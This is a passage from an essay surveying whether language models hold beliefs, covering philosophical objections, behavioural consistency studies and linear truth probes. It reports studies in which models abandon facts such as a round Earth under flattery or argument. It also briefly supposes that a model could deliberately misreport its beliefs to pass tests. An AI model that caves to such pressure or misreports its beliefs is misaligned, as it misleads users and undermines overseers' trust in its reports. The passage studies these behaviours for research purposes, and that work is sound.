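Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text is about, because it has access only to the form of words and would need some connection between words and things to learn their meaning. If they are right, nothing in the model is about backups, so it cannot have beliefs about them.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It listens to two people chatting and learns to imitate one of them, although it has never seen anything on the islands. Then one of the people invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller expect the octopus not to understand the description, because it has only learned patterns of words.

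Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model's connection with things can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's activations. Representation may not even require such a chain. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both. They add that a capable system could form hypotheses about what produced the text it receives, much as scientists do about things too small to see. There is limited direct evidence that models do this, some of it from the models that learned to encode the hidden states behind their training sequences. The objection also does not apply in the same way to models that process images as well as text. The octopus clearly carries information about the catapult, but they reach no firm verdict on whether it has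 an internal representation of one.

The chain through human writing may explain how a model's states can be about backups in general, but only the agent's context can connect them to last night's backup. If a script prints the same note every morning whether or not the backup finished, the note carries no information about whether it did. A query result does carry that information, because the state of the backup determines what the query returns. An agent that runs the query therefore has closer contact with the backup than most people have with Aristotle, and they certainly have beliefs about him.

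### The model is like a library

The psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that language models are a cultural technology that passes on what people have written, as a printing press or a library does. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) calls its version of this view "bibliotechnism". A photocopy of a biography is meaningful because the biographer's words were, and the photocopier needs no beliefs. If a model's text also inherits all its meaning from human authors, we can explain why the text makes sense without supposing that the model believes anything.

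An obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that new sentences can inherit meaning too. For example, a program might take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another at random. If it outputs "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is new and false, but it means something, because the program copied the words from human text and kept the structure of the original. A program that draws single words at random might produce the Shakespeare sentence by chance, but they judge that this output would mean nothing, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of letters. They suggest that an output's meaning depends on whether the process that produced it responds to the intelligibility of its source. A language model seems to meet this condition, since it writes intelligible text after training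 on intelligible text and would write gibberish after training on gibberish.

Newly coined names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and recount some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from human authors if none had used it for him. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it, so even the things named are new. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. The new names are easy to explain if models have intentions, along with beliefs and desires.

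A defender of the library view could look for the missing intention in the people around the model. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The intention might come from the people who rated the model's answers. But models without that training can probably coin names as well.
- It might come from the model's makers, as a thermometer's maker intends each reading to stand for a temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought of. But two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful names.
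- It might come from the user who wrote the prompt. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- It might come from the reader, which they consider the most promising option. But suppose a species of frog evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain" on nights before rain. A listener could learn about the weather from it, and yet the croak would not be an English word.

These answers rest on intuitions that a defender of the library view need not share, and ordinary computing gives some reason to doubt them. A short script can create a temporary folder, give it a name that nobody has used before and refer to it correctly in later commands. Nobody thinks the script has intentions. The natural explanation is that its programmer intended whatever name it generated to stand for that folder, and the user's request could explain "Marion Starlight" in a similar way. Lederman and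 Mahowald are somewhat sympathetic to the view that the new names don't refer to anything, and they claim only that the names provide some evidence that models have beliefs, which seems about right.

### The model lacks the intentions that meaning requires

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's text has even inherited meaning. They argue that:

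- words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions;
- language models cannot have such intentions;
- so the text that language models produce is meaningless.

To support the claim about intentions, they imagine that Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, even though her words would be true as her listeners would naturally interpret them. Her intention seems to determine what she said. Such intentions can be implicit, so a speaker need not be able to describe them, as long as the right concept leads her to use the word.

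Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions. Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, choosing the divisions for efficiency rather than meaning. The word "bat" then receives the same list of numbers whether it stands for an animal or sports equipment. They also imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar and word statistics as English but wildly different meanings. They argue that training on English* would produce exactly the same weights, so nothing in the model depends on what words mean. In their view, we find the model's answers meaningful because we pretend that a competent speaker wrote them, as we might with a trail that an ant happened to leave in the sand.

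Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't show that models have no beliefs. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, someone who knows no French could read French sentences aloud phonetically. Whether those sentences mean anything when she says them is a separate question from whether she has a mind. The claim that models cannot have intentions does threaten the view that they have beliefs, but the reasons for that claim are weaker than they look. The word "bat" enters the model as the same list of numbers in every sentence, but later layers give it different numbers after "The cricketer swung his" than after "The cave was home to a". Researchers can test whether such a difference influences what the model writes next. The difference might still fall short of a concept, but the ambiguity of the word alone does not show that it does.

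The English* example is also less persuasive for agents than for chatbots. If an agent writes a command that deletes a folder, the folder disappears, whatever speakers of English* mean by "delete". The effects of the agent's commands give us a reason to prefer one interpretation of its internal states to another.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply differently, arguing that a word's history can supply its meaning. Suppose Lucy's only belief about Peano is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which she read on an unreliable website. Gödel actually proved it, but when Lucy repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she learned the name from people who used it for him. A model might pick up names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. If she had decided to call her pet aardvark "Peano", the name's history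 would not make her talk about the mathematician. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a very modest intention of this kind may be necessary, but see no clear argument either way about whether models have it.

### Belief talk is a useful fiction

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also starts from the premise that a chatbot's text is literally meaningless. Yet people hold conversations with chatbots and learn from them, as when someone asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and it answers "Ouagadougou". Mallory argues that the best explanation is that these people are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a fictional character, not that they are deluded. If he is right, a chatbot's beliefs would be fictional too, like those of Sherlock Holmes.

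Mallory takes his account of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton. When an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience can imagine the banana as a dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended. A reader could also be entertained by a story that cracks in a rock happened to spell out. Make-believe can also convey facts. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where a real town is by imagining the country as a boot.

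Mallory's main case is ELIZA, an early chatbot. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was more likely imagining that the program was intelligent. She could rationally imagine this while believing that it was not intelligent, but she could not rationally believe both.

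This is a plausible account of the secretary, but people who treat the text of current systems as meaningful might be right, rather than deluded or pretending. Mallory rules this out by appealing to arguments about intentions, conventions and causal chains, so his fictionalism is only as strong as those arguments. He limits his claim to the chatbots that existed when he wrote, and he treats whether a neural network contains representations as a separate question.

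The comparison with make-believe is also harder to apply to agents. The players of a game can decide that the floor is lava, but an engineer's pretending doesn't determine whether an agent will delete a folder. Shanahan notes that saying "My phone thinks we're in the car park" is harmless, because nobody takes such talk seriously enough to ask a watch to get it right next time. People do ask agents to check again, and an agent can respond by running the query and changing its plan. A fictionalist can reply that some fictions are good guides to reality, but the fiction that Italy is a boot is a good guide because Italy really is shaped like one. If the fiction that an agent believes something keeps predicting what it does, we should ask what about the agent makes the fiction work. An interpretationist would say that it is the pattern in the agent's behaviour, and that this pattern is the belief.

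### The model gives up too easily

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how firmly models hold on to basic facts. They call a belief core if giving it up would force many other revisions, as giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would upset all counting and measuring. They do not argue that models have no beliefs, but a sceptic could use their results to do so. Models drop the claim that the Earth is round when a stranger asks to be trusted, and the sceptic could conclude that they never believed it, since someone who did would not drop it for that reason.

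The study used five falsehoods: the Earth is flat, the Apollo landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. It tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The researchers held five conversations with each model about each falsehood, 400 in total. After a model rejected the falsehood, they challenged it up to 20 times. They told it that it was just repeating its training data, asked it to trust a friend over anonymous texts, used its own concessions against it and criticised its way of arguing. They offered no specific evidence for the falsehood. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

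Every model eventually gave in. The October models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough to sway all eight. Some of the February models gave in only to more philosophical arguments. They first agreed that their confidence was only a product of training, then applied that to the fact in question, and finally abandoned the fact.

The results do not show how often this happens, because the researchers counted a capitulation if it occurred in any of the five runs. If the runs were independent, a model that gives way in one conversation out of five would be counted with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The method therefore can't distinguish a model that sometimes gives way from one that always does. The runs were probably not independent, since the researchers used a setting at which the software picks the most probable token each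 time. The paper's methods section also describes stopping each conversation at the first capitulation, while a figure caption describes continuing for all 20 turns. This discrepancy matters because a model that returned to the truth a turn later might only have been humouring the user.

Sokol and colleagues did not give people the same test, but they predict that people would more often keep the belief while admitting that they could not answer the argument. They add that no model did this at the point of capitulation, but that is true by definition, since a model that kept the belief would not have capitulated.

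They are probably right about the appeals to friendship, since few adults would sincerely agree that 2 + 2 = 5 to please a friend. But people may give in to a philosophical argument and still keep their belief. A student who has just read Descartes may say that she suspends judgement about arithmetic, which would count as capitulation, and then check her change at lunch as usual. Her behaviour at lunch is better evidence of what she believes. One of the researchers' prompts also told the model to state the falsehood plainly and without caveats, so a model that complied may only have been following an instruction. A better test would give the model an unrelated task after it capitulated, such as adding up an invoice, and check whether it still relied on the fact. In one conversation, GPT-4o went on to describe a flat world in which distant ships fade into haze, though Sokol and colleagues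 acknowledge that it could have been reasoning from a supposition.

Most beliefs are not core beliefs. Someone who thinks her mother is at a café should change her mind as soon as she hears otherwise. A belief that last night's backup succeeded should give way just as easily to an error message, though not to someone saying "trust me". An earlier abstract of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concluded that all current models "fall short of human-level cognition". The fuller text concludes only that models did not always maintain the five facts under this kind of pressure, and the results support no more than that.

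### Which of these arguments could a better model answer?

The objections that models lack contact with the world and give up too easily could stop applying to a better model, or to the same model with better tools. Agents that query other systems already have more contact with the world, and the February models gave up somewhat less easily. Better systems could also weaken Shanahan's argument, because he thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as systems become able to find things out.

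Better behaviour alone would not answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because they could say that readers supply the meaning of a model's text, however sensible it becomes. Evidence about the model's internal states could still undermine their reasons for denying that it has intentions. The library view and fictionalism are also hard to refute by behaviour, since a defender of the library view could treat any sentence as inherited, and a fictionalist could treat any conversation as make-believe. The same is true of the view that a system which predicts text cannot believe anything, whatever else it does.

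An argument that language models have no beliefs may be correct even if no behaviour could refute it, as a representationalist would point out. But such an argument gives an engineer no reason to expect an agent to act differently from a believer. The core-beliefs study does give her a reason. If a user can persuade a model to change its answer about the shape of the Earth, a user who insists that the backup is fine might also persuade an agent to ignore an error message.

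## Do models act as if they held a stable degree of belief?

The core-beliefs study put pressure on models until they gave up a fact. Another way to look for a belief is to ask a model many questions about the same case, without pressure, and check whether its answers are consistent. Suppose an agent's degree of belief that the backup finished is 0.6. It should then give a figure near 60% when asked for a probability, pick "somewhat likely" from a list of phrases, and accept a bet on the backup at generous odds but decline one at poor odds. If its answers to such questions were unrelated, there would be no point in crediting it with a degree of belief.

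In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models by inferring one hidden number from some of a model's answers and using it to predict the others. An interpretationist would count accurate predictions as evidence of belief, though Smolin and Wilder leave open what belief is.

### Sixteen questions about each case

The cases came from three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile, including age, body mass index and smoking status, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second domain is Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them through discussion and votes. The model reads what one innocent player knew at some point in a game and judges whether a named player is a werewolf. In the third domain, the model forecasts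 the results of social science experiments, such as whether people who have just read about a rising stock market will rate blue-collar workers' year more highly than people who have read about mobile phone networks will.

The model answered 16 questions about each case:

- Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges.
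- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Four gave a rule, telling the model to act if the probability was at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%.
- Four offered a bet that gained 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the event was real and lost 1 point otherwise.
- Four said that missing a real event was 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as costly as a false alarm.

The rules, bets and penalties correspond to the same probability thresholds. If a bet gains r points or loses 1, and p is the probability of winning, it is worth taking when r × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/(r + 1). A bet at 2:1 odds is worth taking above 1/3, and the same threshold applies when a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. Each question came in its own prompt, with the full case and a request to reason first, so the model could not make its answers agree by looking back at earlier ones.

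### From a degree of belief to a decision

Call the hidden number z. It lies between 0 and 1 and has one value for each case. For every yes-or-no question, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

logit Pr(act) = a + b logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The numbers a and b belong to the question and stay the same for all patients. The model's stated probability fixes the scale, because the formula for that answer makes its average equal to z.

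For a bet at 2:1 odds, with b = 2 and a = 1.386, the model is equally likely to accept or decline when the right-hand side is 0. Then logit(z) = −1.386 / 2 = −0.693, so z = 1/3, which is the correct threshold for the bet. If z = 0.6, then logit(z) = 0.405 and the right-hand side is 1.386 + 0.811 = 2.197. This corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the model accepts with a probability of 90%.

The threshold depends on both a and b, but only b determines how sharply behaviour changes around it. The table gives the chance of accepting the same bet for three values of b, with a adjusted to keep the threshold at 1/3.

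| Degree of belief z | b = 0.5 | b = 2 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 41% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 54% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.60 | 63% | 90% | more than 99.9% |

With b = 0.5, the hidden number barely affects the decision. With b = 10, the model follows something close to a strict rule.

They also required b to be positive, so that a higher z always makes acting more likely. Without some such restriction, any behaviour would pass the test, because a single number with enough digits could encode it, with the first digit fixing the answer to one question, the second digit the answer to another, and so on. Wilder points out in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. A clock is one example. The hidden number counts as a belief only if it is connected to action the way a reasonable agent's beliefs would be.

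Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, prove that the connection must be monotone even for agents that are far from perfectly rational. Let v be how much better acting is than not acting, on average, given the agent's degree of belief. For the bet at 2:1 odds, v = 2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1, which rises with z. Suppose the agent chooses its probability q of acting so as to make qv − C(q) as large as possible, where C is some cost that does not depend on z, such as the cost of departing from a habit. If q is the best choice at v and q′ is the best choice at v′, then

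qv − C(q) ≥ q′v − C(q′) and q′v′ − C(q′) ≥ qv′ − C(q).

Adding the two lines cancels every C and leaves (q′ − q)(v′ − v) ≥ 0. So if v goes up, q cannot go down. An agent that took the bet at 0.4 and refused it at 0.6 would not belong to this class, whatever its habits.

### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood questions and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the prediction gave a higher chance of screening to a patient the model chose to screen than to one it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

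The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 across the three domains, and the hidden number accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions tended to rise with z only weakly and with a lot of noise, as in the b = 0.5 column of the table. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve instead of the formula, gave almost no improvement. A second number should have helped if a model's bets had depended on some judgement about each case that its probabilities left out.

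With a strong model, an engineer may not need to ask all 16 questions. For the best models, the stated probability alone captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, counting only performance above chance. For example, if the full set of answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, since chance is 0.50. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

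The hardest version of the test asked for predictions about kinds of question or domains that had played no part in the fitting. For this, they replaced the separate values of a with one formula for all rules, bets and costs:

logit Pr(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. With α = 0, β = 2 and τ = 1/3, this gives the earlier example, and for a bet at 4:1 odds one simply puts in τ = 0.2. They could then fit the formula to rules and costs in two domains and predict bets in the third. For the most capable models, these predictions remained highly accurate and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy fell well below its earlier level.

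This is the strongest result in the study. For strong language models, a degree of belief combined with the stakes correctly predicted bets on a game of Werewolf most of the time. With enough examples, an ordinary statistical model might learn that a language model accepts a particular bet for older patients, but that pattern would not predict how the same language model bets on Werewolf.

### Framing and thresholds

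A model can have a usable degree of belief, z, and still apply the wrong threshold to it. Suppose it gives an event a probability of 60% and turns down a bet that pays 2:1. That is a mistake if the goal is to maximize expected points. But if the model accepts all such bets when its probability is above 70% and declines them when it is below, that probability still predicts which of these bets it takes.

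Smolin and Wilder found that the weaker models' thresholds for acting differed with the framing, although matched rules, bets and costs should all produce the same threshold. Models often demanded a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet, much as a person can be very sure of something and still dislike gambling on it. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, came close to the instructed threshold in every framing. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though these don't work exactly like probabilities.

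That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a shifted belief can produce the same fit as a shifted threshold. For example, a model might become more convinced that a patient is ill whenever the prompt emphasizes the harm of missing an illness. If the shift is the same for every patient on the logit scale, the value of *a* for that question absorbs it, and the fit is the same as for a model with a steady belief and a low threshold. This ambiguity matters less for the strongest models, since their thresholds are close to those set by the instructions, but for the weaker ones it leaves open whether the degree of belief is stable at all.

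### What a stated probability leaves out

In their February study, Yamin and colleagues examined whether a model's stated probability could be the belief it acts on. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. In one conversation, the model stated a probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

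Besides monotonicity, they tested whether the stated probability contained everything the model had inferred about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill but diagnoses only half of them as ill. If the patients it diagnosed turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions contain information that the 30% figure leaves out. The stated probability therefore can't be the whole belief behind the decisions.

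Every model failed this requirement on every task by a strict statistical test, but the failures were often small. Their size was measured by predicting who was really ill, first from the stated probability alone and then with the model's decision added. On average, adding the decision reduced the error by about 5% for GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting and about 15% for Llama. The reduction was largest on the heart disease task, where it averaged 16% across models. On monotonicity, 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task clearly passed, 6 were consistent with choices that never moved the wrong way, and only Llama on the fever cases clearly failed.

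These results agree with those of Smolin and Wilder, who found that the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the truth once z was known. A strong model's stated probability is a good but imperfect measure of whatever guides its decisions, and the error varies by subject.

### Bets against a model's own forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the models' actions often contradicted their reported confidence.

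In the main experiment, the models first gave probabilities for 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then received $100 and a market price for each question and had to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% probability should bet on it if the market price implies 60% and against it if the price implies 80%. No model bet in line with its forecast more than 79% of the time, and in some settings the GPT models chose the opposite side more than half the time. Most of the models had managed a simpler version with a fair coin, so they could generally do the task when the right probability was obvious.

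In another experiment, more directly relevant to agents, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that, according to the prompt, always gave correct answers. They were supposed to search only if they were unsure. A sensible agent would search more often when its confidence was low, whatever level it regarded as "unsure". The correlation between low confidence and searching was usually positive but far from perfect, and it was close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure. An agent that behaved this way might state low confidence in the backup and still delete the files without running the query.

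In the last experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly kept the answers they were confident in and gave up the ones they doubted. The average rank correlation between confidence and persistence was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model is well calibrated if things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but good calibration did not reliably predict whether a model would act on its confidence.

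### How the findings can coexist

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a failure. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best bet given the model's forecast, so a model that was consistently cautious about betting would score badly. Smolin and Wilder estimated the model's threshold from its behaviour, so the same caution would not count against it in their main analysis. This difference can't explain the search results, because the correlation used there also allowed for a different threshold in each model.

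The forecasts and the bets also came from different prompts. The betting prompt stated the market price and told the model to form its own estimate before betting. If a model's first estimate was 0.44, the market price was 0.454, and its new estimate was 0.47, the new estimate would justify betting on the other side. But when the prompt asked for caution about losses, changes this small would justify only small bets. Most models' bets in that condition were further from the ideal than if they had bet nothing, so some larger failure was also involved.

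The results also depended heavily on the method of measuring confidence. One method is to ask the model whether its answer is true and record the probability of the token "T". Another is to ask the original question 100 times and count how often the model gives the same answer. When a user challenged Llama's answers to short factual questions, the correlation between its confidence and its tendency to keep its answer was 0.64 with repeated sampling and −0.89 with token probability. Both calculations used the same behaviour, so at least one method was a poor measure of whatever made Llama keep an answer. Pal and colleagues accept that their measures may partly explain the results, but they also think it plausible that models have no fixed internal confidence to measure.

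In a later experiment, *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) had six small models state a probability and choose an action in the same response, so a mismatch could not come from the model's probability changing between prompts. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. When they reasoned first, only 5 to 8% of decisions did so in three of the larger models. The prompts in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* all asked for reasoning first, which probably accounts for some of its better results.

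The small models also changed their probabilities when payoffs appeared, even though the evidence was the same. When they answered directly, the typical shift was equivalent to 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation, depending on the model, and reasoning did not reliably remove it. This is a more serious problem for the idea of a stable belief than a badly chosen bet. If the value of the old files changes how likely an agent thinks it is that the backup finished, the agent is treating the stakes as evidence.

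Training reduced both problems. The researchers trained each model on its own original probability and the action that followed from it, without ever telling it the true outcomes. After training on worked reasoning, the three larger models that had already reasoned fairly well chose the wrong action less than 2% of the time in familiar kinds of problem, but did worse when the payoffs took an unfamiliar form. Much of the gap between confidence and action in small models therefore seems to arise because they are poor at combining a probability with the stakes. That doesn't explain why the probability itself changes when payoffs appear, since a model with a settled belief would not need to calculate anything to give the same probability again.

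Finally, the studies used models of very different ability. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models look much like the ones that bet against their own forecasts in 2025. But ability is not the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than far smaller models. Running the betting and search experiments on the models that did best in the newer study would be the most direct way to find out how much of the disagreement remains, but nobody has done this yet.

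### Repeated questions and related events

A model with a stable degree of belief should also answer consistently when asked the same question more than once. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found few contradictions when frontier models were tested this way. Models that researchers had trained further on a narrow task, often to study a particular kind of misbehaviour, contradicted themselves much more. Engineers who customise a model with such training should therefore repeat any consistency test afterwards.

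Models have more trouble keeping their probabilities consistent across related events. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 50% chance that it will not. Someone who bet at those figures would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the price rises, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so they would lose 10 cents whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit that a trader could make from models' forecasts about stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold.

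A model could act on a steady 0.6 for one event and a steady 0.5 for its opposite, though the two should add up to 1. Smolin and Wilder's method would not detect this because they asked about only one event per case. Similarly, if half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 40% risk and non-smokers 20%, it should give the whole group 30%. In the medical study, models often broke rules like this one, and those whose decisions matched their probabilities did not necessarily do better. People's probabilities also break these rules, so the failures do not show that models lack beliefs. But an engineer can't safely calculate one of a model's degrees of belief from the others.

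### What a sceptic can still deny

A model could pass these tests without having the kind of belief they test for. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing shows only that the model is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief. A sophisticated enough model could also pass while deliberately misreporting what it believes. A representationalist can add that none of this evidence shows what is happening inside the model.

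A sceptic might also attribute the agreement between answers to the evidence in the prompt. If sixteen competent doctors each answered one question about the same patient, their answers would agree fairly well because they had all read the same profile, even though no single belief produced them. Likewise, a model might work out each answer separately, and the answers might agree because it is good at reading profiles. This would also explain why more capable models score higher.

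Answers that follow one shared piece of reasoning predict each other better than answers from separate runs on the same case. The shared profile can't explain this difference, though the objection still has some force. Errors would provide a further test. If a model greatly overestimates one patient's risk, and also accepts bad bets on that patient and recommends needless screening, all its answers share the same mistake, which would be unlikely if they came from sixteen separate doctors. An interpretationist may not care whether the answers have a common source.

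Some of the remaining dispute is about vocabulary. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman imagines an audience that objects to the word "beliefs" in a talk about models, then to each alternative the speaker offers: "subjective distributions", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability representations". Hullman notes that decision theorists conventionally call an agent's reported probabilities its beliefs, and that nobody complains when the agent is idealised. In this technical sense, it is reasonable to call z a degree of belief for the strongest models. This use of the word implies nothing about experience, so a sceptic who thinks belief requires experience can accept every result above.

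The most practical limit is that these were single-shot decisions, in which each prompt supplied all the evidence and asked for one answer about a yes-or-no matter. An agent that cleans up a server reads a note, makes a plan, runs commands and reads the results. Its degree of belief has to persist through these steps and still respond to new evidence. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes one way to study persistence, a game in which a model secretly chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model could contradict an earlier answer. It could also give compatible answers while the object it would name kept changing, and the transcript alone would not reveal this.

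Engineers can test whether a degree of belief persists more easily in an agent than in a person. Asking a person for a probability can affect what she does next, but an engineer can copy the agent's context at several points in a job, ask the copies, and let the original continue. If the copies answer 0.6 before the plan and 0.95 after it, with no new evidence in between, the agent has become more confident in the backup merely by planning around it.

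## Is anything inside the network a belief?

Sixteen runs of a model can give matching answers without sharing a belief, just as sixteen doctors can, so the answers alone don't show whether they come from one internal state. But researchers can look for such a state directly, because they can record every activation in a network while it processes a sentence. Most start with a linear probe, the simplest kind, and check whether it can distinguish true sentences from false ones.

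### How to train a linear probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual procedure:

1. They collect clearly true and clearly false sentences in equal numbers. Their simplest set has 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer for the last token, the full stop. By then, the model has had the chance to move information there from all the earlier words. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per sentence.
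3. They subtract the average list, μ, from each sentence's list, h, which leaves h̃ = h − μ.
4. They search for 4,096 coefficients, w, that bring the output of the formula below close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones.
5. They test the probe on the 30% of sentences that they held back.

The formula is

p(true) = σ(w · h̃), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w · h̃ means multiplying each coefficient by the matching activation and adding up the results, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

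Suppose a model had only two activations per sentence, to keep the arithmetic short. The average of the four lists below is (2, 2).

| Sentence | h | h̃ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (4, 1) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Rome is in Italy | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Rome is in Japan | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | 0 |

Both coefficients start at 0, so the probe outputs 0.5 for every sentence. The errors (label minus output) are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each h̃ by its error and adding the results gives (3, 0), and training moves w in that direction. A step of half that length makes w = (1.5, 0). The outputs are now 0.95, 0.82, 0.18 and 0.05, so one step classifies all four sentences correctly. Real training takes many small steps. If "Madrid is in Spain" produced the activations (3.2, 0.5), the trained probe would output σ(1.5 × 1.2),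 or 0.86.

Researchers call w a "truth direction" because moving a sentence's activations along it raises the probe's output. The probe's only input is these activations, so if it does well on new sentences, the activations must contain some information that correlates with truth.

### What else the probe could be detecting

In the example, the first activation is high when a sentence pairs Paris with France or Rome with Italy. It might record that the sentence is true, that people often write the two names together, or that the model gives the sentence a high probability. We can't distinguish these possibilities using the four sentences in the example, or even thousands more of the same kind.

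In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that this problem is hard to avoid. People can only label sentences whose truth they are sure of, and those sentences also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and common in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these properties would score about as well as one that detected truth. Nobody could safely label the claim that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment, although measuring the model's belief about that claim would be much more interesting than measuring its belief about where Paris is.

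Common misconceptions can help show whether a probe detects what a model believes or what people often say. For example, many people say that bats are blind, which is false. If a probe gives "Bats are blind" a high score, it may be detecting popularity, or the model may share the misconception. If the model, whenever someone asks, explains that bats can see, popularity is the better explanation.

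There is a little evidence against the popularity explanation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a 2026 paper, lists among its limitations that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. But the researchers trained a second probe to separate claims that people of a past era believed from claims that were false even by that era's standards. The second probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so moving along one would barely change the position along the other. This suggests that the truth probe was not just detecting that somebody once believed the claim, though it could still have been detecting what people commonly say today.

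Even an accurate probe may not measure the model's own degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares based on his own bad predictions. Similarly, training adjusts a probe to make its outputs accurate, whether or not the model uses that information the same way.

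### Othello and the first truth probes

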